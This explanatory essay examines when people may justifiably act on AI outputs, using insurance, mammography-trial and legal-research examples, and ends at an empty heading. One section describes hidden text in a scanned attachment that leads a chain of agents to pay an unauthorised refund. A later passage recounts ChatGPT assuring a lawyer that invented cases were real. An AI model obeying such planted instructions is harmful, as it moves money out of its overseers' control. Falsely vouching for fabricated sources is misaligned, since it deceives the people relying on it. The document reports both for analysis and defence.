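# Justified reliance: when an AI output may be acted upon in consequential work

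## What does it mean to rely on an AI output, and when is that justified?

Justified reliance is acting on the output of an AI system with adequate and current grounds for doing so. It matters most in work whose results bind people or are hard to undo, such as paying an insurance claim, filing a brief with a court, starting a treatment or stopping a benefit. Organisations now give parts of this work to AI models, and a person or another program then acts on the outputs. An output can prove right even though nobody had good reason to act on it, or wrong even though everyone who acted on it had excellent reasons. People usually rate a model by the share of its outputs that are right, but that share is therefore not enough to determine whether a particular person may act on a particular output at a given time.

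Philosophers have long written about reliance, mostly between people. Researchers in human-computer interaction measure it in experiments, computer scientists write conditions for it into the software between a model and a payment system, and courts examine it after something has gone wrong. These groups use many of the same terms but often mean different things by them.

### A payout of $4,800

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that handles claims with an agent, a program in which a language model plans steps and calls other software. The agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one claim at $4,800. In a slightly different case, a model reads the claim file and proposes paying $4,800, and a claims handler accepts or refuses the proposal. The money is hard to recover once paid.

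The benchmark *InsClaimBench* (2026) tests models on insurance claim decisions. Its worked medical example derives the correct payout from ten yes-or-no judgements, including whether the event fell within the insurance period and whether a statute bars payment. A figure like $4,800 therefore depends on several smaller findings, and it can look ordinary even when one of them is wrong.

### Output, decision, action

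Three separate events occur between a model's proposal and the payment to a claimant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) shows why they should be kept distinct, using the example of an imagined revenue department where three AI agents handle citizens' grievances. One citizen attaches a scan containing text that is invisible to people but readable by a model. The text states that the matter is settled and instructs the reader to issue a refund of 5,000 rupees and close the file. The intake agent accurately summarises the attachment. The second agent treats the summary as part of the file and asks the third, which has access to the refund tool, to process the refund. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that no step in this chain is a bug.

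On this analysis, the words "process the refund" are an output, or information. When a planning component adopts them as its next step, it makes a decision, and the control on that decision concerns what the planner may decide and on what grounds. When a tool call with live credentials moves the money, that is an action, and the control on it concerns the authority the caller holds at that moment. If a system passes the model's text straight to the payment tool as a command, output, decision and action become a single step, with no point at which anyone could refuse the refund.

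In the insurance case, the proposal to pay $4,800 is the output, the handler's acceptance is the decision, and the transfer is the action. Hours or days may separate them. The handler relies on the proposal as soon as they use the figure as a premise for a further step, such as telling the claimant what to expect, even before any money is transferred. A handler who reads the proposal and discards it has not relied on it.

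### Reliance, trust and belief

Trust is an attitude towards a tool, while reliance is acting on its output. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, takes this distinction from human-factors research and applies it to the New York court system's rules on AI. The documents that impose duties on lawyers there hardly mention trust, which Williams finds understandable because law regulates conduct, not attitudes.

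Trust and reliance don't always go together in practice, either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people deciding with AI advice, notes that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. A handler with a long queue and no time to rework each file is in roughly that position. Others trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without having assessed its advice. Asking people how much they trust a model is therefore a poor way to find out whether they rely on it well.

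According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat trust as a kind of reliance, but not as mere reliance. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call what trust adds an "extra factor", which often takes the form of responsibility, commitment or goodwill. The difference shows when something goes wrong. A patient whose physician misdiagnoses her may feel betrayed and demand an explanation, whereas a driver whose car won't start can only be disappointed. Whether an AI model could ever betray an insurer is disputed, but the insurer can decide whether to pay a claim without answering that question.

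Belief is harder to separate from reliance, and philosophers disagree about how to do it. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* treats reliance as a matter of action and trust as a kind of belief. Alonso (2014), in *What is reliance?*, holds that reliance is itself a cognitive attitude, more closely tied to guiding thought and action than ordinary belief is. Both accounts agree that whether to rely on something depends on practical reasons. A handler who is only fairly sure of the $4,800 may be right to pay it, because the claimant's roof is open to the rain and another week of inquiry would do more harm than a small error. But since the money can't be recovered, even a handler who is quite convinced may still have to wait. In what follows, reliance means acting on an output or using it as a premise for action, whatever the person believes or feels about the system.

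### Accuracy, confidence scores and calibration

Three statistical terms come up often, and one invented example illustrates them all. Suppose the insurer tests its model on 100 old claims whose correct payouts the insurer already knows. The model gives each proposal a confidence score between 0 and 1, meant to express how likely the proposal is to be correct. Eighty proposals score 0.95, and 76 of them are correct. The other 20 score 0.60, and 12 of them are correct.

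Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, here 88 of 100, or 88%. Calibration is how closely the scores match the frequency of correct outputs. Here the match is exact, since 76 of the 80 proposals scored 0.95 were correct (95%), as were 12 of the 20 scored 0.60 (60%). If the model had given every proposal a score of 0.99, its accuracy would still be 88%, but its calibration would be poor.

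A threshold rule accepts an output when its score, or the system's accuracy, exceeds a fixed number. If the insurer accepts everything scored above 0.90, it pays eighty claims without further inquiry. It gets four of them wrong and cannot tell from the scores which four they are.

In human-factors research, "calibration" can also describe a person. In Williams's usage, a lawyer is well calibrated when her confidence in a tool matches what the tool can do. She can therefore trust a model too much or too little even when its scores are perfectly calibrated.

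### Judging reliance by its outcome, or by what one could expect

Experiments on AI advice mostly use the term "appropriate reliance", most commonly defined as accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues that it is a bad standard.

Fok and Weld give two reasons against judging whether reliance on AI advice was appropriate by how the decision turned out. First, nobody can apply this standard when deciding whether to accept the advice, because the result is not yet known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. Second, the standard treats identical cases differently. Suppose two loan applications have exactly the same details and the same AI forecast that the borrower will repay, but one borrower repays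 and the other defaults. Relying on the forecast then counts as appropriate for one loan and inappropriate for the other, although no banker could have told them apart.

Under their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, it is appropriate to accept the AI's advice when one can expect the AI to do better than the human, and to reject it otherwise. If a person has been right 60% of the time on some task and the AI 99.999%, the person should take the AI's advice when unsure, even in the rare case where it turns out to be wrong.

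Whether reliance is justified then depends on what information goes into the expectation, and Fok and Weld list several possibilities. Past performance alone may justify deferring to a strong system, but a policy based only on it can never make the human and the AI together better than the better of the two. A policy that also considers the details of the case can. For example, an experienced photographer lets the camera set the exposure on most days but overrides it in snow, where she knows it goes wrong. A person can also consider the advice itself, for instance by accepting each "yes" from a system that almost never gives a wrong "yes" and checking each "no".

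Outcome grading is still widespread. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of scoring appropriate reliance in their 22 studies, all of which compare people's choices with the correct answer. Ten studies counted how often people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten looked only at disagreements, and measured whether people switched from their own wrong answer to the AI's right one or kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong. The remaining two measured whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the decision. These methods can give different results even on easy cases. If a handler calculates $4,800 and then sees the model propose the same correct figure, this counts as appropriate reliance under the first method but is not counted under the second. Such scores are a reasonable measure of how well a group distinguishes right advice from wrong in a laboratory,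 where the experimenter knows the answers and luck averages out over many trials. A handler working on a single file can't score her reliance this way because she doesn't have the correct answer to compare against.

An insurance payout can be correct by luck. Suppose somebody has attached the repair estimate for a different car to a claim. The model takes its $4,800 figure from that estimate, and the handler accepts the figure without opening the estimate. The claimant's own repairs also happen to cost $4,800. Judged by outcome, the handler's reliance was appropriate. But nothing in the file supported paying this claimant that amount, and by accepting the figure unchecked, she would have approved the same payment if the repairs had cost $900.

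In the unlucky version, the estimate is for the right car and comes from a garage the insurer has used for years. The policy was in force, the handler has checked the figure against the estimate, and the sum is within her limit. Months later it emerges that the garage measured the damage wrongly, an error no check by the insurer could have caught. The repairs should have cost $3,900, so the insurer has lost $900. Judged by the outcome, the handler over-relied, but her reliance was justified because she had every reason to pay that anyone could ask for.

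Strategy grading gives the right answer in the unlucky case. In the lucky case, the answer depends on what the handler takes into account. If she considers only the model's record, and it is better than her own, then under this rule she should accept the output despite the wrong estimate. Accepting counts as a mistake only if the expectation includes the contents of this file. The rule also only compares the model with the handler. A model that is right 55% of the time beats a handler who is right 50% of the time, but both may still be too unreliable for a payment that cannot be recovered, when a phone call to the garage would settle the matter. Nor does the rule cover whether the handler is entitled to approve the payment.

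### A working definition

These gaps suggest four questions to ask before acting on an AI output:

1. Is this output supported?
2. Does the support still apply?
3. May this actor take this action?
4. Is the support strong enough for what is at stake?

Reliance is justified when, at the time of acting, the output is well supported, that support is still current, the person acting is entitled to do so, and the stakes permit acting despite any remaining doubt. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other three hold. Support is missing if the estimate is for the wrong car, and it can lapse if a revised estimate arrives between the approval and the payment. Entitlement can be missing even when the facts are correct. Bhadane and colleagues describe a junior underwriter who approves cover on property insured for $8.2 million, which the software allows but the company's rules reserve for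 a senior colleague. Their design also accounts for the stakes. If some doubt remains, an action can go ahead under observation if the company can reverse it or make up for it, and goes to a human reviewer if the company cannot.

An output can be wrong even when the answer to all four questions is yes, as it would be for the garage that measured wrongly. Software can check that the required documents are present, where each came from and whether they agree with one another, but Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot establish that the resulting judgement is correct in substance.

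The four questions synthesize work by several authors, none of whom poses them in this form. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) comes closest. It formally defines "justified reliance" as a reliable claim combined with current evidence, authority and a check on the proposed change to the world. Authors disagree about what counts as support, above all about whether a good track record can be enough without reasons that bear on the case.

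Other authors use similar terms differently. For Durán and Pozzi, reliance on AI already includes the justification that a system produces scientifically valid outputs, so "unjustified reliance" would be an odd phrase in their vocabulary. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) define "warranted reliance" as a relation between one user and one output. They object that behavioural scores cannot distinguish a user who accepted a correct answer after examining the evidence from one who accepted it because the interface looked confident. Warrant in their sense requires the system to make its limits visible, to let users inspect and contest its outputs, and to treat them as people whose own knowledge counts. This asks more than the four questions in one respect, because a handler who could not challenge the model's figure through the system would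 lack warrant for the $4,800 even if she had confirmed it by telephone. It asks less in another, because none of the three conditions concerns her authority to pay.

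## Can a system's track record justify relying on it?

An insurer that has tested its model on thousands of old claims and found it usually right has an obvious reason to act on the next output. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this kind of reason can be enough, though mostly about people's beliefs. According to reliabilism, it can, because a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs.

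Alvin Goldman gave the theory its best-known form in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates his starting point with a man called Arthur, who has good grounds for two beliefs that together imply a third. Arthur believes the third only because he hopes it is true. Although his grounds support this belief, it is unjustified because it came from wishful thinking, which often leads to false beliefs. Sight, memory and careful reasoning are usually right, so they justify the beliefs they produce. Goldman left open exactly how often a process must be right, but it can be less than 100% of the time and should be well over 50%.

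Under reliabilism, a person can be justified in a belief without knowing how the process that produced it works. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, borrow an example about two birdwatchers who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert recognises the bird, and her belief is justified even if she can explain it only by saying that she knows birds. By the same reasoning, a user can justifiably believe a neural network with a very good record of identifying birds without knowing which features of the picture it responds to. Smart and colleagues think that people who adopt machine learning are mostly reliabilists in practice, whether or not they have heard of the theory.

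### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism suits large models because nobody can check every step that leads to an output. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such processes epistemically opaque, meaning that the user does not know all the elements that matter to whether the result is justified. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek responded with computational reliabilism, the view that a belief from a reliable computational process is justified even if the process is opaque.

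Someone deciding whether to use a model needs evidence that it is reliable. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán calls such evidence "reliability indicators" and looks for it in how people build, test and discuss the system, rather than in the algorithm itself. He sorts the indicators into technical, scientific and social ones.

The technical indicators concern the software's quality and performance. Validation compares outputs with independent data, such as how earlier patients' illnesses actually developed. Verification checks that the program does what its designers specified, and robustness analysis checks that small changes in inputs or settings do not overturn the results. A track record of successful use is also a technical indicator. These indicators give evidence that errors are rare under the conditions tested.

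The scientific indicators connect the model to what experts know. Experts choose the data, settings and concepts that go into it, and they can judge whether its outputs fit the rest of their field. This gives users a reason to think that the model measures what they take it to measure, which high accuracy alone does not. Durán gives the example of a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It was about 95% accurate. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real regularity in the photos. Durán still denies that its output could justify believing that someone is a criminal. The network used no accepted theory of crime, and nobody assessed its outputs against one.

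The social indicators come from debate, replication and trials among the people who use a system or have a stake in it. They can expose assumptions that testing missed. One model's prediction that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk was statistically accurate, but it was based on outcomes of care that differed with the patient's background. Physicians expected it to predict how patients would fare under the same standard of care. A physician who sent an asthmatic patient home because of the low score would have misread it. Debate can also set limits on use. After an AI system identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, other researchers warned that it could leave patients open to other viruses. The scientist who had led the work advised against giving it to people with weakened immune systems.

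No single indicator guarantees reliability, and a system may be reliable in one place but not another. IBM's Watson for Oncology did well in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local clinicians in South Korea and Denmark. Durán leaves open how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. That matters in practice to an insurer whose model has excellent test results but was built without advice from anyone who handles claims.

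### When one error outweighs a good record

Suppose two models each decide 970 of 1,000 insurance claims correctly. One makes 30 errors of less than $50 each. The other makes 29 such errors and also wrongly denies a claim for an emergency operation. Few people would rely on the two models equally, even though their accuracy is the same.

Humphreys's objection to reliabilism concerns "statistically insignificant but serious errors". He argued that one such error can be enough to stop us regarding an algorithm as reliable, however little it changes the error rate. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* illustrates the point with the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, taken over from Ariane 4, failed when converting a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity to 16 bits. The software had worked on the earlier rocket and in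 all the tests for the new one, so it was reliable judged by frequency alone.

Durán accepts that such errors are a serious problem for reliabilism, but denies that a system must lose its status as reliable each time one occurs. His response depends on the cause of the error.

| Cause of the error | Example | Durán's response |
|---|---|---|
| A random fault | A miscalculation on one run that does not recur on the next | Run the system again under similar conditions. Keep the assessment if the error does not recur, and look for a systematic cause if it does. |
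| An indicator that holds only under certain conditions | Face recognition designed for bare faces, then used on people in masks | Suspend the assessment until the old conditions return or the method can handle the new ones. |
| The wrong indicator | The "criminal faces" network, whose makers relied on accuracy alone | Adopt a better indicator once one is available, and give up the beliefs it undermines. |
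| A missing indicator | NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs | Let the relevant community examine the output and, if necessary, override the earlier assessment. |

NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody assessing the system had considered that possibility.

The conditions have limits, some of which Durán admits. Nobody can rerun a rocket launch, so he treats Ariane 5 as a case of the wrong indicator, and he doubts that his conditions cover every serious error. The conditions also mostly help people judge a system after an error has come to light, whereas Kathryn's physicians needed to judge it beforehand. Durán defends reliabilism and thinks that cross-checking every output would defeat the purpose of using the algorithm, but he says that a flag as serious as Kathryn's calls for further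 scrutiny of that particular output. In critical cases, then, the user still has to go back to the patient's file.

Humphreys's position is also hard to apply as a rule. Any model or person who handles enough claims will eventually make a grave mistake. If an insurer stopped relying on each of them after one such mistake, it would soon have no model or person left to decide claims. His objection does show that an error rate is incomplete without a description of the errors.

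### What a good record does not give the person affected

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing an output, but not that it can morally justify a decision with severe consequences for someone. They discuss COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. A prisoner cannot tell the program about extenuating circumstances, and the score rests on what happened to large groups of other people. Smart and colleagues argue that for a decision to be morally justified, people must be able to challenge it and someone must be answerable for it. Because a good track record provides neither, they want organisations to put a "wrapper" of human procedures around the model, through which people can contest its outputs and hold its designers and users to account.

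Reliabilists can reply that their theory already allows new information to overturn a belief, through a condition Goldman added in 1979. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice sees a red vase in good light, and a friend tells her that it is a white vase under red lamps. Her belief that the vase is red is then no longer justified, although reliable eyesight produced it. But this condition concerns what Alice may believe once the friend has spoken, so it does not give the prisoner a right to speak.

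A better reply is to concede the point and give reliability a narrower role. Reliability can help show that an output is well supported, while the institution that uses the output provides the hearing and the accountability. Smart and colleagues' own remedy fits this division, since the wrapper leaves the opaque model in place. A record of 97% might support the insurer's refusal to pay, but it would not excuse giving the claimant no way to dispute that refusal.

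### The user and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, raise a different objection, that a theory meant to guide action must assess the person together with the machine. In their example, a rescue robot that helps police investigate radiation hazards might label an object "door, 100%" on its screen. An inexperienced officer may take this as proof beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Similarly, the robot's radiation map is designed for solid sources, and an officer who does not know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable process for another.

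How reliable a system must be also depends on the stakes. Schmidt and Blatt use a well-known example in which someone postpones a trip to the bank because she remembers that it opens on Saturdays. Her memory seems good enough if a mistake would cost her a small fine, but she ought to check the opening hours if it would be disastrous. Philosophers disagree about whether the higher stakes make her belief less justified or only make it unwise to act on. On either view she should check before driving home, so the disagreement matters little for reliance.

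Finally, Schmidt and Blatt require reasons that the user can actually obtain. Because a police officer cannot test the robot's software and a claims handler cannot audit a language model, Schmidt and Blatt propose independent certifiers. These certifiers would receive a description of the system's main components, design choices and known problems, and would examine both how it performs and how people use it. A handler could then cite the certificate as her reason for relying on the system, though this leaves open whether she also needs grounds of her own.

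Computational reliabilism can absorb much of this. Durán and Formanek already required users to have reasons for thinking a process reliable, and Durán now includes in the process the setting in which people design, use and maintain the algorithm. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, go further and apply the theory to a human and an AI working as a team. They treat past "complementarity" as one indicator of the team's reliability. A team achieves complementarity on a set of cases when its error is lower than that of either member alone:

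error of the team < min(error of the human, error of the AI)

If a handler alone is wrong on 15% of claims, the model alone on 10%, and the two together on 7%, the team meets the standard because it makes fewer errors than either member alone. Like strategy-graded reliance, this standard is only comparative, so a poor team can meet it if its members do even worse alone. Ferrario and colleagues also point out that, like outcome grading, it can be applied only in hindsight, and that a good overall result can hide failures in a subgroup.

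### 97% on all claims, 80% on this kind

A high overall accuracy figure can hide such a failure. Suppose the insurer's records cover 10,000 claims, and the model was right on 9,700 of them, or 97%. Of the 600 claims for hail damage, it was right on 480, or 80%. On the other 9,400, it was right about 98% of the time. The $4,800 claim on the handler's desk is for hail damage to a car. If she goes by the overall figure, she will expect 3 wrong payouts in every 100 claims like this one, when she should expect 20.

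The 80% figure applies to this payout because the handler knows which kind of claim she has. The 97% is an average over claims that are mostly unlike this one. The insurer can still use it to estimate the number of errors across all its claims, as long as the mix of claims stays the same.

But hail damage may not be the right category either. Suppose 400 of the hail claims came with a single repair estimate, and the model was right on 372 of them (93%). The other 200 came with conflicting estimates, and it was right on 108 (54%). If the present claim has conflicting estimates, the relevant figure is 54%. The handler could narrow the category further, to claims with the same garage and make of car, and find five past claims, with the model right on all of them. But a model with a true accuracy of 80% would get five in a row right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The narrowest possible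 category contains only the present claim. Accuracy there is either 0% or 100%, and the handler can't tell which without already knowing whether the output is right.

This is the reference-class problem, which reliabilists face as the "generality problem". When Smith sees a maple tree outside his window on a sunny afternoon, the process behind his belief could be described as perception, vision, or recognising a maple in sunlight, each with its own success rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Beebe proposes using the broadest category that contains the case and that no relevant distinction would divide into parts with different success rates. Critics reply that this either fails to pick out a single category or leads back to a category containing only the case itself, in which being reliable just means being right.

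Beebe's idea still gives the handler a useful working rule, which is to keep dividing the record as long as each division changes the accuracy and leaves enough cases to measure it. She would stop at the conflicting estimates and take 54% as her figure, which is far too low for a payment that cannot be recovered. Even a well-chosen percentage describes a group of claims, and whether it can settle an individual claim is a separate dispute.

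A relevant difference can also go unnoticed until a system is in use. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography model on past scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. It would have recalled 6.5% of them for further examination. In 2023 they ran it at two services without letting it affect anyone's care. For about the first two weeks, its recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

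Part of the record did carry over. The model still separated cancers from healthy breasts about as well as before, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the threshold score for recalling someone did not carry over. In the older data, the model had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer type of machine and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor, which hinted at the problem. The newer machine accounted for fewer than 6% of the two machines' scans, so the difference hardly affected the average. Other systems have done worse outside their original setting. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a model for detecting sepsis, already in clinical use, that scored only 0.63 on the same scale in an independent test.

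### How confident may one be in a system?

Given these uncertainties, a careful user will have some confidence in a system but not certainty. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, asks when this degree of confidence, or credence, is justified. He calls a system trustworthy if it still does what its designers committed it to do in a given setting, for example by staying accurate, fair and secure. A system can lose these properties after deployment as the world around it changes.

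A credence is a number between 0 and 1, so Ferrario needs an objective probability to compare it with. He imagines a company deploying many copies of a system in different places. After a year, some copies still meet the minimum standard and others do not, and each has some objective probability *r* of meeting it. A user's credence *c* is "vindicated" if it equals *r*. It is justified if it results from a reliable method of assessment, one that tends to produce a high proportion of credences close to the true probability:

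|*c* − *r*| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest gap that still counts as close. Suppose *r* is 0.80 for the copy at one of the insurer's branches, and ε is 0.05. An auditor examines recent errors, changes in the claims and the latest software update, and arrives at a credence of 0.78. If her method comes within 0.05 of *r* in nine out of ten assessments, her credence is justified. A colleague who arrives at exactly 0.80 because he likes the interface has a vindicated credence but not a justified one. If the auditor's method had led her to 0.60 on this occasion, her credence would have been justified but inaccurate.

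Computational reliabilism concerns whether the process behind an output is reliable. Ferrario asks instead whether the user's way of judging the system is reliable, so his account includes the user from the start. Its main difficulty is that nobody can observe *r*. Ferrario introduces *r* largely for theoretical purposes and suggests that researchers estimate it from a system's history, such as past malfunctions and retraining. A justified credence also does not by itself justify relying on the system. A justified credence of 0.30 is a good reason to stop using the system, and even one of 0.95 does not show whether the estimate in a particular file is for the right car.

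### The Swedish mammography trial

A record of a model's accuracy on past cases does not show what people do with its outputs, which a randomised trial can measure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to one of two screening procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk mammograms to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

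The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided in advance to count the AI procedure as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 0.65 to 1.18, so the procedure met that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the interval includes 1, so chance could explain the difference.

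The evidence that the AI procedure found more cancers at screening is firmer. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it detected, was 80.5% (338 of 420), compared with 73.8% (262 of 355) for the standard procedure. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez summarises, found that detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

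These figures describe AI and radiologists working together under a particular division of labour. No one could have predicted them from the model's accuracy alone. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnostic cases by itself, but physicians with access to it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those without. An insurer that wanted evidence like the Swedish trial's would have to assign claims at random to handlers with and without the model and compare the two groups' wrong payouts.

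A screening programme with similar equipment, the same AI system and experienced radiologists has good grounds for adopting the Swedish procedure. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun adopting it. A radiologist in such a programme can justifiably read a low-risk scan alone, because the trial tested exactly this arrangement.

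The trial does not support letting the AI clear scans without a radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every scan. It covered one country, one type of mammography device and one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so programmes that differ in these respects need their own evidence. The researchers did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. ecancer quotes the trial's lead author, Kristina Lång, calling for continuous monitoring wherever hospitals introduce such tools. A clear result does not rule out cancer. Of the 420 cancers in the AI group, 82 were found only after screening had missed them, so a woman who later finds a lump should not take her clear result as a reason to wait.

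## Must the person who relies have grounds of their own?

An independent certificate gives a claims handler a reason to rely on a model, but it contains no information about the particular claim she is handling. Karnatak and colleagues define warrant as a relation between one user and one output, so on their account two people can receive the same answer when only one of them is justified in using it. They ask whether a particular user, in her situation, has adequate grounds to rely on the output, check it, dispute it or leave it alone.

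Karnatak and colleagues take the idea from the philosophy of testimony, the study of when one person may believe what another tells her. A good informant is competent, which includes knowing the limits of her competence. She is also responsive to the people who depend on her, which means that they can tell whether to believe her and that she treats them as people who know things too. Karnatak and colleagues ask only whether a language model's outputs work as if it met these standards, without supposing that the model knows or intends anything.

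### Humility, access and resistance to injustice

Warrant has three conditions: limits are visible (epistemic humility), users can inspect and contest outputs in practice (epistemic access), and nobody's knowledge is discounted because of who they are (resistance to epistemic injustice). Karnatak and colleagues list seven properties under these conditions, and the insurance case can illustrate them.

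| Condition | Property | What it would mean for the $4,800 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | Limits the user can act on | The system flags the unsigned estimate and suggests calling the garage, instead of warning that AI makes mistakes. |
| Humility | Limits that persist through a conversation | The flag stays when the handler asks whether the system is sure. |
| Access | A checkable link between claim and evidence | The handler can see whether the estimate supports the figure. |
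| Access | Inspectable retrieval | She can see why the system used this estimate and not a later one. |
| Access | Contestability | She can correct the figure or send it back. |
| Resistance to injustice | Equal credibility | The claimant's account counts the same whatever name is on it. |
| Resistance to injustice | Adequate recognition | A claimant who asks for an explanation gets as full an answer as a broker would. |

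Humility differs from accuracy, because a system can give a correct answer while overstating how sure anyone should be, or invent an answer but mark it as unverified. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case, ChatGPT instead assured a lawyer that cases it had invented were real.

Karnatak and colleagues call the three conditions "non-fungible", meaning that strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. A system that shows its limits and its sources may still draw only on sources that leave out some groups. If it shows its limits and respects its users but does not show its sources, nobody can check it. If it shows its sources and respects its users but sounds more certain than the evidence allows, people will not know when to check it. Karnatak and colleagues therefore want a separate minimum for each condition rather than an averaged score.

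This shows that each failure is a defect, but not that each one makes every act of reliance unjustified. Suppose the model outputs $4,800 with far too much confidence, and the handler opens the estimate anyway and finds that it supports the figure. Good access has made up for poor humility, at least for her and for this claim. Karnatak and colleagues can answer that users have little reason to check a system that always sounds certain. That is a good reason for an insurer to demand both properties from software that hundreds of handlers will use, but it doesn't make this handler's payment a mistake.

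### Real cases that do not support the claim

Legal research tools attach court decisions to their answers so that lawyers can check them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three such tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement, or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. These figures combine both kinds of error, so they do not give the rate of unsupportive citations alone.

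In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a California decision on car searches, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is a real case, but it overturned *Arturo D.* A lawyer would have had to read *Lopez*, not just confirm that it existed, to find the error. For this reason, Magesh and colleagues consider such citations potentially more dangerous than invented ones.

In a statement that Price (2024) reproduces in *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for this kind of research and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. The company then gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

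These tools are now old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the tests came before Lexis's Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025). The newer measurements cover other products or other errors:

- Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four products with lawyers working without generative AI on about 200 questions in July 2025. The products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%, on a scale that combined accuracy, quality of sources and presentation. Lexis and Westlaw were not among the four, an absence that Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* put in its headline.
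- Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents. In the best of them, a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, 1.23% of citations were to cases that did not exist or whose names and references did not match. For the later GPT-5.1 it was 6.57%. They did not count real cases cited for something the court never held.
- Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested that last kind of error more directly. He gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings the cited case stood for. In 1,670 items he had removed the right holding, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six generative models available in October 2026 chose a holding anyway in 38% to 86% of those items. All six were cheap models, running with little or no reasoning.

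A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that Westlaw and Lexis give answers that sound reasonable but often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. Demir reports that 933 of 2,203 court matters in a public database of AI hallucinations involved a real authority cited for a proposition it does not support. The database includes only cases where somebody noticed a problem, so it gives no error rate, but it does show that lawyers and litigants still file such citations. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 test on the current Lexis and Westlaw products.

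All this evidence is about outputs, and Karnatak and colleagues accept that the 2024 test bears on only one of their three access properties, the link between claim and evidence. The best support for making warrant depend on the user is Liu and colleagues' observation that people who represent themselves in court usually have no subscription to the commercial databases that hold many decisions. A lawyer with Westlaw can check an answer by reading the cited case in a few minutes, but a tenant fighting an eviction may receive the same answer and have no practical way to check it.

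### Refusals and résumés

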